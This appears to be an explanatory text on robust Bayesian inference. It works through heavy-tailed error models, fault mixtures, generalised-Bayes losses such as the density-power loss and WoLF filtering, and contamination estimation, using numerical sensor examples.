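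The true hypothesis may also be missing from the list. Nowak proposes a safeguard for when the goal is to find the hypothesis with the fewest errors on typical questions. The learner uses a third of its questions for soft-decision search, which produces one candidate. It draws another third at random and takes as a second candidate the hypothesis that the fewest answers contradict. The remaining third are random questions on which the two candidates disagree, and the learner keeps the candidate that matches more of the answers. With n questions in total, the expected error rate of its choice is at most √(3/n) above that of the better candidate. That margin is 10 percentage points for 300 questions and 1 point for 30,000.

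## Error models that let extreme readings be ignored

A numerical sensor can be wrong by any amount, so the learner needs a probability for every size of error. With Gaussian errors, one faulty reading from the pipe's distance sensor took 46 favourable reports to undo. The learner could instead allow a 1% chance that a reading is faulty, in which case it could fall anywhere along the 80 metres of pipe. The same reading would then divide the odds of segment 3 against segment 7 by only about 790, and seven favourable reports would undo it.

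This error model applies the mixture of a nominal model and a fault model to numerical readings. Once a reading is beyond a certain distance from what the learner expects, moving it further away makes it shift the posterior less, which is the reverse of the usual effect.

### Readings of 3, 6 and 10

Suppose a learner's prior for a quantity is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and its sensor's errors are also Gaussian with variance 1. The prior and the reading are equally precise, so the posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean and the reading. A reading of 3 gives 1.5, a reading of 10 gives 5, and a reading of 1,000 gives 500. The posterior variance is 1/2 in every case, so the learner is as confident after a reading of 1,000 as after a reading of 3.

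Now suppose the error is Gaussian with probability 99% and uniform between −50 and 50 with probability 1%. If the sensor is working, readings have a variance of 2 (1 from the prior and 1 from the sensor), and the density of a reading y is 0.282 × e^(−y²/4). If it is faulty, the density is about 0.01 for any reading well inside the range. For a reading of 6, the two explanations have these weights:

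working: 0.99 × 0.282 × e^(−9) = 0.0000345

faulty: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The probability that the sensor was working is therefore 0.0000345 ÷ 0.0001345, or about 26%. The mean would be 3 if the sensor was working and would stay at 0 if it was faulty, so the posterior mean is 0.257 × 3, or about 0.77.

| Reading | Mean, Gaussian errors | Mean, 99% Gaussian and 1% uniform | Mean, Student-t errors |
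|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.11 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

With the mixture, the posterior mean is half the reading times the probability that the sensor was working. That probability stays close to 1 for small readings and then drops quickly, because e^(−y²/4) soon falls far below the constant density of a fault. The mean therefore peaks at about 2.2 for a reading of 4.7, and for readings above 5.6 a fault is more probable than a working sensor.

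A fault model should cover every reading the sensor can produce, whatever the true value. In this example, a fault cannot produce an error of 60, and a Gaussian error that large is almost impossible. After a reading of 60, the least improbable explanation is a fault with an error just under 50 and a true value just over 10, so the posterior mean jumps to 10.1.

The last column uses a Student-t distribution, which needs no separate fault model. Its density is proportional to (1 + z²/γ)^(−(γ+1)/2), where z is the error divided by a scale σ, and γ is the degrees-of-freedom parameter. For large errors, the density falls as a power of their size, |z|^(−(γ+1)), rather than exponentially. The distribution is Cauchy when γ = 1 and approaches a Gaussian as γ grows. The table uses γ = 4 and σ = 1. The influence of a reading y peaks when y is between 3 and 4, then declines roughly as 5/y, much more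 gradually than with the mixture.

Laplace errors, whose density falls as e^(−|z|), have heavier tails than Gaussian errors, but they only cap the influence of an extreme reading and do not make it decline. With the same prior and a scale of 1, the posterior mean approaches 1 as the reading increases.

Desgagné and Gagnon (2016), in *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation*, trace the first robust Bayesian regression to Box and Tiao, who in 1968 modelled errors as a mixture of two Gaussians, with the larger variance for outliers. West extended the idea in 1984 to a family of heavy-tailed distributions that includes the Student-t.

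### Whether the posterior follows the prior or the reading

Statisticians say that two sources of information conflict when they point to very different values. If the prior and the error model are both Gaussian, the learner compromises between the prior and the reading. After a reading of 10, its posterior is centred on 5, a value that neither source supports because it is five standard deviations from both the centre of the prior and the reading.

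*Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) credits de Finetti with noticing this behaviour in 1961 and Lindley with suggesting heavy-tailed distributions as a remedy in 1968. Dawid proved in 1973 that, under certain conditions on the tails, a sufficiently distant outlier has no influence on the posterior. In 1979, O'Hagan replaced Dawid's conditions with ones that are easier to check.

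Suppose the values 0 and 1 are both near the centre of the prior and the reading is 10. Under Gaussian errors, the likelihood of 1 is about 13,000 times that of 0. Under Student-t errors with γ = 4, the ratio is only 1.66, and it falls to 1.05 for a reading of 100. As the reading moves further away, the Student-t likelihood becomes flat across the region where the prior has most of its probability, and multiplying by a flat function leaves the prior unchanged.

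The likelihood still has a peak near the reading, so the prior must also be small enough there to cancel that peak. The posterior therefore stays with the prior if the errors have the heavier tail, and follows the reading if the prior does. Swapping the two distributions in the last column of the table gives a Student-t prior and Gaussian errors, with posterior means of 1.91, 5.14 and 9.49 for readings of 3, 6 and 10. Gagnon (2021) studies this arrangement as a remedy for prior information that conflicts with the data.

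If the prior and the errors have the same Student-t distribution, a distant reading produces a posterior with two equal peaks, one near the prior's centre and one near the reading. The posterior mean is halfway between them, as it was with two Gaussians, but values near the mean are now improbable.

O'Hagan introduced the term credence for the weight that a source carries in a conflict. If the tails of a density fall as |z|^(−c), its credence is c. A Student-t distribution with γ degrees of freedom therefore has a credence of γ + 1, and Andrade and O'Hagan treat a Gaussian's credence as infinite. Variances determine how much each source counts while the sources agree, but the tails determine this when they conflict. Observations that agree add their credences. Three readings close together, each with γ = 4, have a combined credence of 15, against 5 for a single reading far away. A group of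 good readings can therefore override an outlier even if the prior is almost flat and every reading has the same error model.

### When the learner must also estimate the spread of the errors

So far the learner has known the scale σ of the sensor's errors. If it has to estimate σ from the same readings, an outlier could also mean that the sensor is noisier than it seemed.

An error model is wholly robust if an outlier's influence disappears as the outlier moves towards infinity, so that the posterior approaches the one the other readings would produce alone. It is partially robust if the influence remains limited but does not disappear. Student-t errors are wholly robust for a single unknown location when σ is known, but only partially robust when σ is unknown.

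Apart from a shift by the location, the density of a reading y is f(y/σ)/σ. For a Student-t distribution, this is proportional to σ^γ ÷ |y|^(γ+1) far from the centre. The factor in y cancels when the learner rescales its posterior, but σ^γ remains. With γ = 4, each distant outlier therefore multiplies the odds of a doubled σ against the original by 16, however far away it is. Andrade and O'Hagan trace this to the fact that a change of scale multiplies the reading, while a change of location only adds to it, which makes no difference far out in a tail that falls as a power.

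The remaining factor also affects regression, in which the learner estimates a line or surface, for example to describe how a sensor's output changes with temperature. Gagnon and Hayashi (2023), in *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression*, simulated 20 points along a line with a slope of 1 and then moved the last point further and further away. They compared the limit of the posterior as the point moved away with the posterior obtained by deleting the point.

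| Degrees of freedom γ | Slope, point deleted | Slope, point infinitely far away | Increase in posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.039 ± 0.035 | 1.039 ± 0.037 | 6% |
| 4 | 1.034 ± 0.038 | 1.030 ± 0.045 | 18% |
| 10 | 1.027 ± 0.040 | 1.022 ± 0.072 | 80% |

The outlier hardly changes the estimated slope, but it makes the learner less certain of that estimate. At γ = 10, one bad reading in 20 nearly doubles the estimate's standard deviation.

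Removing the factor σ^γ requires tails heavier than those of any Student-t distribution. Desgagné and Gagnon use log-regularly varying distributions, whose tails fall roughly as 1/|z| times a negative power of log |z|. Because the exponent on |z| in the denominator is exactly 1, the scale σ cancels from the main term and remains only inside the logarithm. There, dividing y by σ subtracts log σ from log y, which has less effect as y grows.

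The usual choice is the log-Pareto-tailed normal distribution, which matches the standard normal exactly in the centre and has very heavy tails outside it. In the common setting, the central part extends to 1.64 standard deviations on either side and holds 90% of the probability, and the exponent on the logarithm in the tails is about 2.7. With this setting, an outlier 100 units away multiplies the odds of a doubled σ over the original σ by about 1.55, and one a million units away by 1.15, compared with 16 for the Student-t. The outlier's effect on σ approaches zero as its distance grows, but very slowly.

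Gagnon and Desgagné (2026), in *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, show that this slowness matters with real data. They fitted a line to data from an experiment that measured how quickly rats crossed a box after different numbers of electric shocks. Several points lay off the main trend, but not very far. Although the log-Pareto-tailed model is wholly robust, these points pulled its line noticeably away from the majority. Student-t models with about one degree of freedom performed well, which surprised Gagnon and Desgagné because those tails are lighter. The flatter centre of the Student-t density helped. In a second data set with more variables, the log-Pareto-tailed model did better than the Student-t models, though outliers still influenced it significantly.

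A probability density that is positive for every possible error cannot become constant beyond some threshold, because the area under it would be infinite. Such a model can therefore give a distant reading a weight that approaches zero but never reaches it. This restriction does not apply to a sensor with a limited range, because a uniform fault model over that range has a finite area. For other sensors, a learner that gives distant readings zero weight has to use a likelihood that is not a probability distribution.

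### How many outliers the learner can tolerate

Gagnon and Hayashi prove that Student-t regression is partially robust if the number of outliers is no larger than either of these limits, where n is the number of readings and p the number of coefficients (two for a straight line with an intercept):

n/2 − p + 1/2 and (n − p − 2) ÷ (γ + 1)

A straight-line fit to 20 readings can tolerate up to eight outliers at γ = 1, three at γ = 4 and one at γ = 10. With many readings, the tolerable share of outliers is about 1/(γ + 1), or one in five at γ = 4.

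The second limit follows from the factor σ^γ. When σ is large, each good reading contributes a factor of about 1/σ, which favours smaller scales, and each outlier contributes σ^γ, which favours larger ones. An outlier at γ = 4 therefore cancels the effect of four good readings on the scale. If there are too many outliers, the limiting posterior puts so much weight on large σ that its integral is no longer finite.

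The first limit is that the proof works only if there are enough good readings to outweigh the outliers. For any fixed line, it is easy to calculate how an outlier's likelihood changes as the outlier moves away. But the posterior also contains a total over all possible lines, including those that follow the outlier. Gagnon and Hayashi show that the lines that follow the outlier contribute too little to matter. A line that passes close to a distant outlier can pass close to at most one good reading, since two good readings would fix the line somewhere else. All the other good readings are then far from the line and make it improbable.

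With log-regularly varying errors, the condition no longer depends on a tail setting. Desgagné and Gagnon prove whole robustness for a line through the origin when the good readings outnumber the outliers that pull the slope up and also outnumber those that pull it down, with the two groups counted separately. With 25 readings, the learner can reject 12 outliers if they all pull the same way, or 16 if eight pull each way, which leaves nine good readings.

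These theorems describe outliers with extreme values of y, the quantity that the line predicts. A reading taken under extreme conditions is harder to reject because the fitted line can tilt toward it. Suppose an engineer calibrates a sensor at temperatures of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 degrees, and once at 100 degrees. If the last reading is wrong by 100 units, an ordinary least-squares line misses it by only 0.9 units more than if it were correct. A reading's leverage is the share of a change in its y value that the fitted line follows at that point, and here it is 99%. Hayashi (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model*, proves that Student-t errors partially reject a single outlier when, among other conditions, its leverage is below one half. The later theorem by Gagnon and Hayashi drops the leverage requirement, but it holds the conditions of the reading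 fixed and lets only y go to infinity. In the calibration example, the engineer would do better to take more readings near 100 degrees.

O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) warned in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* that the theory of heavy-tailed models was far from covering models as complex as those in routine use. Statisticians have since extended it to several kinds of regression, but anyone who builds a more elaborate model still has to test its robustness by simulation, for example by changing one reading and plotting the posterior mean against its value.

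### What the protection costs

Anscombe (1960) argued in *Rejection of Outliers* that rules for rejecting outliers are like insurance policies, not significance tests. Heavy-tailed error models are also like insurance, because they protect the learner against bad readings but make its estimates less precise when every reading is good.

When the errors really are Gaussian, Student-t regression with γ = 4 still converges on the right coefficients, but Gagnon and Hayashi find that its variance is about 10% larger than that of least squares. The learner therefore needs about 10% more readings to reach the same precision. Gagnon and Hayashi consider this loss reasonable and recommend values of γ around 4. More pessimistic assumptions lose more precision. Sivia, in *Dealing with Duff Data*, treats a sensor's quoted error as a lower bound on its real error, which produces heavy tails but also makes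 the central peak of the likelihood about twice as wide. The mixture in the table loses less precision, because a working sensor produces a reading beyond 5.6, where a fault becomes the more probable explanation, only about once in 15,000 readings.

After a reading of 6, the mixture gives a posterior with one peak at 0, where the estimate would stay if the reading were faulty, and a smaller peak near 3. The mean, 0.77, lies between the peaks and describes neither. The standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.6, so the learner is less certain than it was before the reading. This is reasonable after such an ambiguous reading, but a program that stores only a mean and a variance doesn't record that the added uncertainty comes from having two peaks. A program that searches for the highest point of the posterior may stop at the wrong peak.

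Lowering the assumed fault rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the posterior mean after a reading of 6 from 0.77 to 2.33, but makes almost no difference after a reading of 3 or 10. The choice of rate therefore matters most for moderately distant readings, which are also the hardest to judge as faulty or genuine. Records of past faults are the best basis for choosing the rate.

With Gaussian errors, two numbers describe the posterior however many readings arrive. With the mixture, each reading may be good or faulty, so 20 readings produce more than a million combinations, each with its own Gaussian. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) handle this with Gibbs sampling, which draws random values for one unknown at a time. The program starts with a guess at which readings are faulty and draws a value for the quantity from the Gaussian posterior that follows from that guess. It then uses that value to draw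 a new guess about each reading, and repeats these steps many times. With a small change, the program can also estimate the fault rate. A learner with a short list of hypotheses, such as the eight pipe segments, doesn't need sampling, because it can evaluate the mixture likelihood for each hypothesis directly.

### Readings that are surprising but true

The learner with the mixture will also ignore an extreme reading when it is correct. If the true value is 10, the first reading of 10 has almost no effect on the learner, even though that reading may be the most important one it ever receives.

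Given the learner's assumptions, ignoring the extreme reading is the right response. Among readings more than 6 units from zero, faults outnumber genuine readings by about 400 to 1, so a learner that followed all of them would be wrong far more often than one that ignored them. The objection is stronger against the assumptions themselves, particularly the standard normal prior, which makes a true value near 10 e^50 times less probable than one near 0.

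If extreme values are possible, the prior should have a heavy tail too. With a Student-t prior at γ = 4 and the same mixture for the errors, a single reading of 10 has about a 55% chance of being genuine. The learner cannot tell whether the reading is genuine, but it knows this and can take another.

Even with the original prior, the learner can recover, because it has reduced the weight of the true value but not to zero. After one reading of 6, the posterior mean was 0.77. A second, independent reading of 6 raises it to 3.9, almost the 4 that purely Gaussian errors would give, because faulty readings are spread over 100 units and two of them would rarely agree so closely. For a value of 10, the learner needs more readings. Five readings of 10 bring the mean to only 2.0, and a sixth brings it to 8.5. With the Student-t prior, two readings of 10 are enough for the learner to recover.

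The learner can recover in this way only if it keeps the readings it has discounted, or the full posterior. If a program deletes outliers on arrival, it judges each new reading of 10 against the original prior, without the support of earlier readings, and deletes it too.

Six readings of 10 could also come from a stuck sensor, so a heavy-tailed error model does not replace a model of persistent faults. In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, Box (1979) argued that statisticians should keep standard methods of inference, make their models more realistic, and consider dependence between successive errors as well as heavy tails.

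## Replacing the likelihood with a loss that limits outliers

The learner can keep a simple sensor model and change Bayes' rule instead of adopting a heavy-tailed error model. One reason to do this is that Bayes' rule can give outliers too much influence when the sensor model is wrong.

### Where the posterior settles when no hypothesis is right

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a hypothesis is from the process that really produces the readings:

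KL divergence of H = average of log(P(reading | true process) ÷ P(reading | H))

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that even under misspecification, when no hypothesis together with the sensor model describes the data, nearly all the posterior probability ends up on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence, given certain technical conditions. The divergence is an average over readings as they actually occur, including faulty ones. Because it uses the logarithm of the probability a hypothesis gives each reading, giving a very low probability to something that happens now and then greatly increases its divergence. A minority of faulty readings can therefore determine which hypothesis is closest.

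Suppose that one reading in five from the pipe's distance sensor is stuck at 65 metres, while the others centre on the leak at 25 metres. If the learner assumes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 4 metres, as before, it will come to favour the segment whose middle is nearest to the average reading, which is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 65 = 33 metres. That is segment 4, whose middle is at 35 metres. The learner becomes certain of segment 4 as readings accumulate, although the good readings centre on segment 3 and the faulty ones on segment 7.

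Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, showed that a learner may fail to settle even on the closest hypothesis. In their simulations, about half the data points had no noise, while every model on the learner's list assumed equal noise everywhere. The list contained the right curve, but the posterior favoured needlessly complicated curves that predicted new points badly. This happens because a blend of bad hypotheses can predict the data better than any single hypothesis, and Bayes' rule favours the blend. Berk's theorem does not rule this out, because its conditions can fail for an infinite list, and with a long finite list it may describe the learner's behaviour only after a great many readings.

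### Updating on a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, propose that a learner who doubts its likelihood should score each hypothesis with a loss instead. The result is a generalised posterior:

posterior weight of H = prior weight of H × e^(−η × loss of H on the reading)

The learner then rescales the weights as usual. The learning rate η sets how strongly the readings count relative to the prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and η is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule.

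The loss determines what the learner estimates, which is the mean of the readings for squared distance and the median for absolute distance. In the pipe example, the median reading is about 26 metres, so a learner that uses absolute distance in metres settles on segment 3. The average loss is 10.6 for segment 3, 14.0 for segment 4 and 32 for segment 7.

Bissiri and colleagues argue that this is the only acceptable formula. Their main requirement is coherence, which means that the learner must reach the same posterior whether it processes two readings together or one after the other. The losses from the two readings add, so the factor for the total loss must equal the product of the factors for each loss, and an exponential has this property. Multiplying weights by 1/(1 + loss) would fail the requirement, because two readings with a loss of 1 each would give a factor of 1/4 if the learner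 processed them in turn and 1/3 if it processed them together.

In the fuller argument, the learner chooses as its posterior the set of weights that minimises the average loss on the data plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Bissiri and colleagues show that, within a broad family of possible penalties, only the KL divergence makes this choice coherent. With that penalty, the weights that minimise the total are those in the formula.

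### Discounting every reading equally

The simplest change is tempering, which raises every likelihood to the same power η between 0 and 1. Grünwald and van Ommen proposed this repair for their regression problem, along with a method for finding η from the data.

Tempering makes the learner less confident, but it does little against outliers. In the earlier example with a prior mean of 0 and variances of 1, a reading of 10 moves the mean to 3.3 instead of 5 when η is 0.5, but a reading of 100 still moves it to 33. In the pipe example, the learner still becomes certain of segment 4 but needs more readings to do so. More generally, Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, prove that for large samples a single exponent changes the width of the posterior but not its centre, while separate weights for each observation change both.

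In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson justify tempering by having the learner condition on the model having produced readings close to the observed ones, rather than exactly those readings. If the learner measures closeness by KL divergence and has an exponential prior for the size of the mismatch, the result is approximately a tempered posterior, with the likelihood raised to the power α/(α + n). Here n is the number of readings and α reflects how good the learner believes the model is. With α = 100, a hundred readings count as 50 and ten thousand count as 99, so the learner never becomes certain, however much data it collects. Tempering suits a model that is slightly wrong everywhere better than one that is right for most readings and badly wrong for a few.

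### Discounting each reading by its fit

To resist outliers, the learner has to discount the readings that fit badly and leave the rest alone. The density-power loss does this:

loss of H on y = −(1/γ) × p(y | H)^γ + (1/(1 + γ)) × ∫ p(x | H)^(1+γ) dx

Here p is the density that the hypothesis gives to a reading, and γ is a positive constant. As γ approaches zero, the loss approaches the negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The second term matters when the learner also estimates the spread of the errors. Without it, the learner could lower its loss by making the density very narrow and tall around a few readings. If the spread is fixed and the hypotheses differ only in where they center the density, the second term is the same for all of them and can be dropped.

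Between two neighbouring hypotheses, the first term changes by p^γ times as much as the log-likelihood would, so each reading is weighted by its own density raised to the power γ. For Gaussian errors and γ = 0.5, a reading one standard deviation from the hypothesis has 78% of the weight of a perfect fit. At three standard deviations it has 11%, and at ten it has a fraction of about 10^(−11).

The loss is also bounded. With errors of standard deviation 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 1, no single reading can change the odds between two hypotheses by more than a factor of 3.5. With a Gaussian likelihood, a miss of ten standard deviations can change them by a factor of e^50. The limit applies to good readings too, so the learner needs several of them to become confident.

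The γ-divergence leads to a similar loss in the form of a ratio. Let S be the average of p(y | H)^γ over the readings, and C the expected value of S if H had produced them all. The learner favours hypotheses with a large S^(1+γ) ÷ C^γ. If 30% of the readings lie so far away that every plausible hypothesis gives them a density near zero, S falls by about 30% for all of these hypotheses and their ranking hardly changes. But this loss depends on an average over all the readings and is not a sum of separate losses for each reading, so the learner must keep the old readings and recalculate, and the coherence argument no longer applies.

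### WoLF: a Kalman filter that weights its readings

A learner that tracks something in motion, such as a vehicle, has to update quickly and cannot keep every reading. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which applies Bayes' rule to a changing quantity and assumes all errors are Gaussian. At each step it predicts the next reading, then corrects its estimate by a fixed share of the difference between the predicted and actual readings. This makes it vulnerable to outliers, like any learner that assumes Gaussian errors.

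Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, fix this with the weighted observation likelihood filter, or WoLF. Its loss is the usual negative log-likelihood times a weight that shrinks as the reading y moves away from the predicted reading ŷ:

loss = −W² × log P(y | H), where W² = 1 ÷ (1 + (y − ŷ)²/c²)

The constant c is a soft threshold. A reading at a distance of c from the prediction counts half as much as one that matches the prediction exactly. The filter calculates the weight once, before it compares hypotheses, so the posterior remains Gaussian. WoLF is therefore a Kalman filter that divides the sensor's error variance by W² before each update.

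In the same example, with a predicted mean of 0 and variances of 1, WoLF's posterior mean is W²y ÷ (1 + W²), and its variance is 1 ÷ (1 + W²). With c = 2, it compares with the Kalman filter as follows:

| Reading | Weight W² | Mean, Kalman filter | Mean, WoLF | Variance, Kalman filter | Variance, WoLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
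| 10 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

WoLF's posterior mean peaks at 0.71 for a reading of 2.8, then falls back towards the prior mean as readings get larger. Its variance also returns to the prior's value of 1, because a reading given no weight doesn't reduce the variance. Like a heavy-tailed error model, WoLF discounts extreme readings even when they are correct.

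Duran-Martin and colleagues also describe two other weights. The first uses the distance measured in standard deviations of the sensor's error, which matters when a reading has several components with different precision. The second is 1 up to a fixed threshold and 0 beyond it, so the filter discards distant readings. The smooth weight gives the same formula for the posterior mean that West derived in 1981 from a heavy-tailed likelihood, with Cauchy errors.

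Because the weight depends on the current prediction, the order of the readings matters even when the quantity does not change. Starting from the prior in the table, WoLF's mean ends at 0.16 after readings of 3 and then −3, and at −0.16 after the same readings in reverse. The Kalman filter's mean ends at 0 either way. The first reading moves WoLF's prediction towards itself, so the second looks more like an outlier. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) studies coherence for losses that depend on the current prior, and replaces ordinary additivity with a version that evaluates each part of the loss using the beliefs held at that stage. This version helps justify an update for readings in a given order, but it does not remove WoLF's dependence on the order.

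### The posterior influence function

The posterior influence function measures how much the posterior changes when one observation is replaced by an arbitrary value. Duran-Martin and colleagues define it as a KL divergence:

PIF(yᶜ) = KL divergence from the posterior with the original reading y to the posterior with the replacement yᶜ

A posterior is robust to outliers in their sense if this quantity stays below a fixed limit for every possible replacement. Suppose the original reading in the example was 0. For the Kalman filter, both posteriors have variance 0.5 and their means differ by yᶜ/2, so the influence is (yᶜ)²/4, which is 25 for a replacement of 10 and 2,500 for a replacement of 100. For WoLF, the influence is 0.27 and 0.15 for the same replacements, and it peaks at about 0.55 for a replacement near 3.

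The proof for WoLF shows that the divergence stays finite by bounding the changes in the variance and the mean. The weight lies between 0 and 1, so the variance stays between that of an ordinary update and that of no update. The correction to the mean is at most a constant times W² × |y − ŷ|. For a distant reading, W² is about c²/(y − ŷ)², so the product is about c²/|y − ŷ|, which shrinks as the reading moves away. The same proof holds for any weight if both it and W² × |y| are bounded. The Kalman filter doesn't meet the second condition because its weight is always 1.

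This guarantee covers one bad reading at one step. If many readings in a row err in the same direction, each can move the estimate a little, and the movements add up.

### How WoLF performed in tests

Duran-Martin and colleagues first simulated an object moving in a plane, with 500 runs of 1,000 steps each. In one version, the errors had very heavy tails. In the other, 5% of the readings were centred on twice the object's true coordinates, as a software bug or a data-entry mistake might produce. They compared WoLF with the Kalman filter and with two robust filters that repeat their calculation several times per reading, one of which estimates whether each reading is an outlier while the other re-estimates the error variance.

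With heavy-tailed errors, both WoLF versions followed the object more closely than the three other filters. With doubled coordinates, WoLF and the filter that judges outliers recovered the path, but the other two did not. The WoLF version with a hard cutoff occasionally made much larger errors when coordinates were doubled. WoLF took about as long to run as the plain Kalman filter. The outlier-judging filter took 2.0 times as long with heavy-tailed errors and 3.7 times as long with doubled coordinates, and the filter that re-estimates the variance took 1.2 and 5.3 times as long.

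A second test trained small neural networks on several standard data sets, one example at a time, after replacing 10% of the target values with random numbers between −50 and 50. Overall, only the two WoLF versions were both faster and more accurate than the usual gradient method. The third test used a simplified model of the atmosphere with 100 variables, and each reading had a one in a thousand chance of being replaced by the value 100. WoLF's best version was about as accurate as an existing robust filter but depended less on the choice of threshold. The existing filter reduces an outlier to the threshold and then uses it, so a threshold that is too high still lets in a large error.

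The researchers tuned each method on the first run by minimising the same error they later reported. In the tracking test, this required knowing the object's true position. An engineer without a known path to calibrate against must choose c another way and may get worse results. WoLF also assumes that the engineer knows the sensor's normal error variance and that the posterior has a single peak, and it does not protect against sudden disturbances to the object itself.

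Duran-Martin's later thesis, *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025), combined WoLF with a method that detects when a relationship between variables has changed. On simulated data with heavy-tailed errors, the version without WoLF mistook outliers for changes and so split the series into too many segments.

### Hölder–Bayes: estimating how many readings are bad

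The methods so far protect the estimate but don't measure how much of the data is faulty. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, July 2026) introduced Hölder–Bayes, which estimates the model's parameters together with the contamination ε, the share of observations that come from some other source. Unlike a mixture model, it doesn't need a description of what the faulty readings look like.

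The method multiplies the model's density by 1 − ε, so that the model has to account for only that share of the data, and then applies a density-power loss. For a fixed hypothesis, the best value of ε has a simple form:

ε = 1 − S/C

S and C are the same averages as in the γ-divergence. If 20% of the readings are so far away that they contribute almost nothing to S, then S is about 80% of C and the formula gives about 0.2. The γ-divergence cannot provide this estimate because its ratio stays the same when the density is multiplied by a constant, so ε cancels.

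The formula requires the outliers to lie where the model gives little density. Fujisawa and colleagues measure this with the tail overlap, the average of p^γ over the outliers. Suppose that readings are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, that γ = 0.5, and that 20% of the readings come from a second source with the same spread. The formula gives 19.95% if the second source's centre is 6 units away, but only 9.7% if it is 2 units away, even when the learner already knows the right parameters. They prove that with unlimited data, if the loss curves steeply enough around its minimum, the squared error in the parameters and ε is at most a constant times the contamination multiplied by the tail overlap. The method can therefore tolerate a large share of bad readings if they are far enough away.

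To find individual outliers, the program draws many values of the parameters and ε from the posterior. For each draw, it flags the worst-fitting fraction ε of the readings. It then calculates how often it flagged each reading across the draws. The method has no model of faults, so this frequency is not the probability that the reading is faulty.

Fujisawa and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 observations and contamination from 0 to 40%. In a regression where faulty values were 6 units too high, the method estimated the contamination at 39.9% on average when the true level was 40%. Its typical error on clean test data stayed near 1, the level of the noise, while the error reached 2.60 for ordinary Bayesian regression and 2.32 for a Student-t model with four degrees of freedom. Predictions using the γ-divergence were about as accurate as the method's. In one example with 20% contamination,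 the method estimated 195 outliers, close to the expected 200, but its 95% interval ran from 137 to 251.

They then added errors averaging 6 standard deviations to about 20% of the training values in three real data sets. On the two robot-arm sets, the prediction error was 46% and 40% lower than with ordinary Bayes. On one of these, the program removed an average of 1,351 readings, about 97% of which were faulty, and missed fewer than 1% of the faulty ones.

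On the third set, California house prices, the average error fell from 1.57 to 0.97, but results varied greatly between the five random splits of the data. The method estimated 24% contamination, more than Fujisawa and colleagues had added. A straight-line model fits house prices poorly, and the method counts anything the model cannot fit as contamination. In all these tests the artificial errors were large, which keeps the tail overlap small and favours the method.

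### How many bad readings an M-posterior can withstand

Marusic and colleagues provide a theory for a large class of these methods. An M-estimator, such as the mean or the median, is the value that minimises a total loss over the data, and an M-posterior is the generalised posterior for the same loss. They prove that, under standard conditions, the M-posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the M-estimator as the amount of data grows. The score, which is the slope of the loss as the hypothesis changes, determines robustness.

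The Huber loss is a standard example. For a reading at distance r from the hypothesis, the loss is r²/2 up to a threshold c and c × |r| − c²/2 beyond it. Its slope never exceeds c, so a distant reading pulls no harder than one at the threshold. Marusic and colleagues use a second version of the posterior influence function, which measures the change in the posterior density at each point when an infinitesimal share of the data moves to an arbitrary value. They show that, under mild conditions on the prior, this influence is bounded if the score is bounded, but unbounded under the Gaussian loss.

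They also define a posterior breakdown point, the smallest share of readings whose replacement can move the posterior arbitrarily far. For the ordinary Gaussian posterior it is 1/n, which means replacing one of the n readings is enough. For a symmetric convex loss with a bounded score and a flat prior, it is one half.

A breakdown point of one half prevents unlimited errors, but serious errors are still possible. Suppose a learner uses a Huber loss with c = 1 and a flat prior on 100 readings with standard deviation 1, and 40 of the readings are extremely high. The 60 good readings balance the constant pull of the other 40 at about 1.1 units above the true value. The posterior standard deviation is only about 0.2, so the learner is confident of a value more than five posterior standard deviations from the truth.

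With a Gaussian prior, no amount of contamination can move the posterior arbitrarily far, because the prior's pull grows with distance and the readings' pull does not. The posterior can still move far, though. If all 100 readings in the example are extremely high and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean is 100. Marusic and colleagues consider the absence of a breakdown point undesirable for bounded losses, because the posterior then cannot reveal a catastrophic failure. A bounded loss also needs a proper prior, since with a flat prior over an unlimited range the weights have an infinite total.

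### Setting the learning rate

Unlike a likelihood, a loss has no scale of its own. In the pipe example with absolute distances, a typical reading multiplies the odds of segment 3 against segment 4 by about 32 if the program measures the loss in metres, but by only 1.003 if it uses kilometres. The learning rate has to correct for such choices, and an error in it makes the learner overconfident or needlessly slow. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that without this calibration against the prior, the posterior loses its probabilistic meaning.

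Grünwald and van Ommen choose the rate that makes hypotheses drawn from the posterior best predict each new reading. Lyddon and colleagues match the width of the posterior to the variation the estimate would show over repeated samples. Both methods can require many repeated calculations. For the density-power loss, Fujisawa and colleagues offer a shortcut. They use the rate that would result from first rescaling the data to a standard deviation of 1. For a single quantity, that rate is the variance of the readings raised to the power γ/2.

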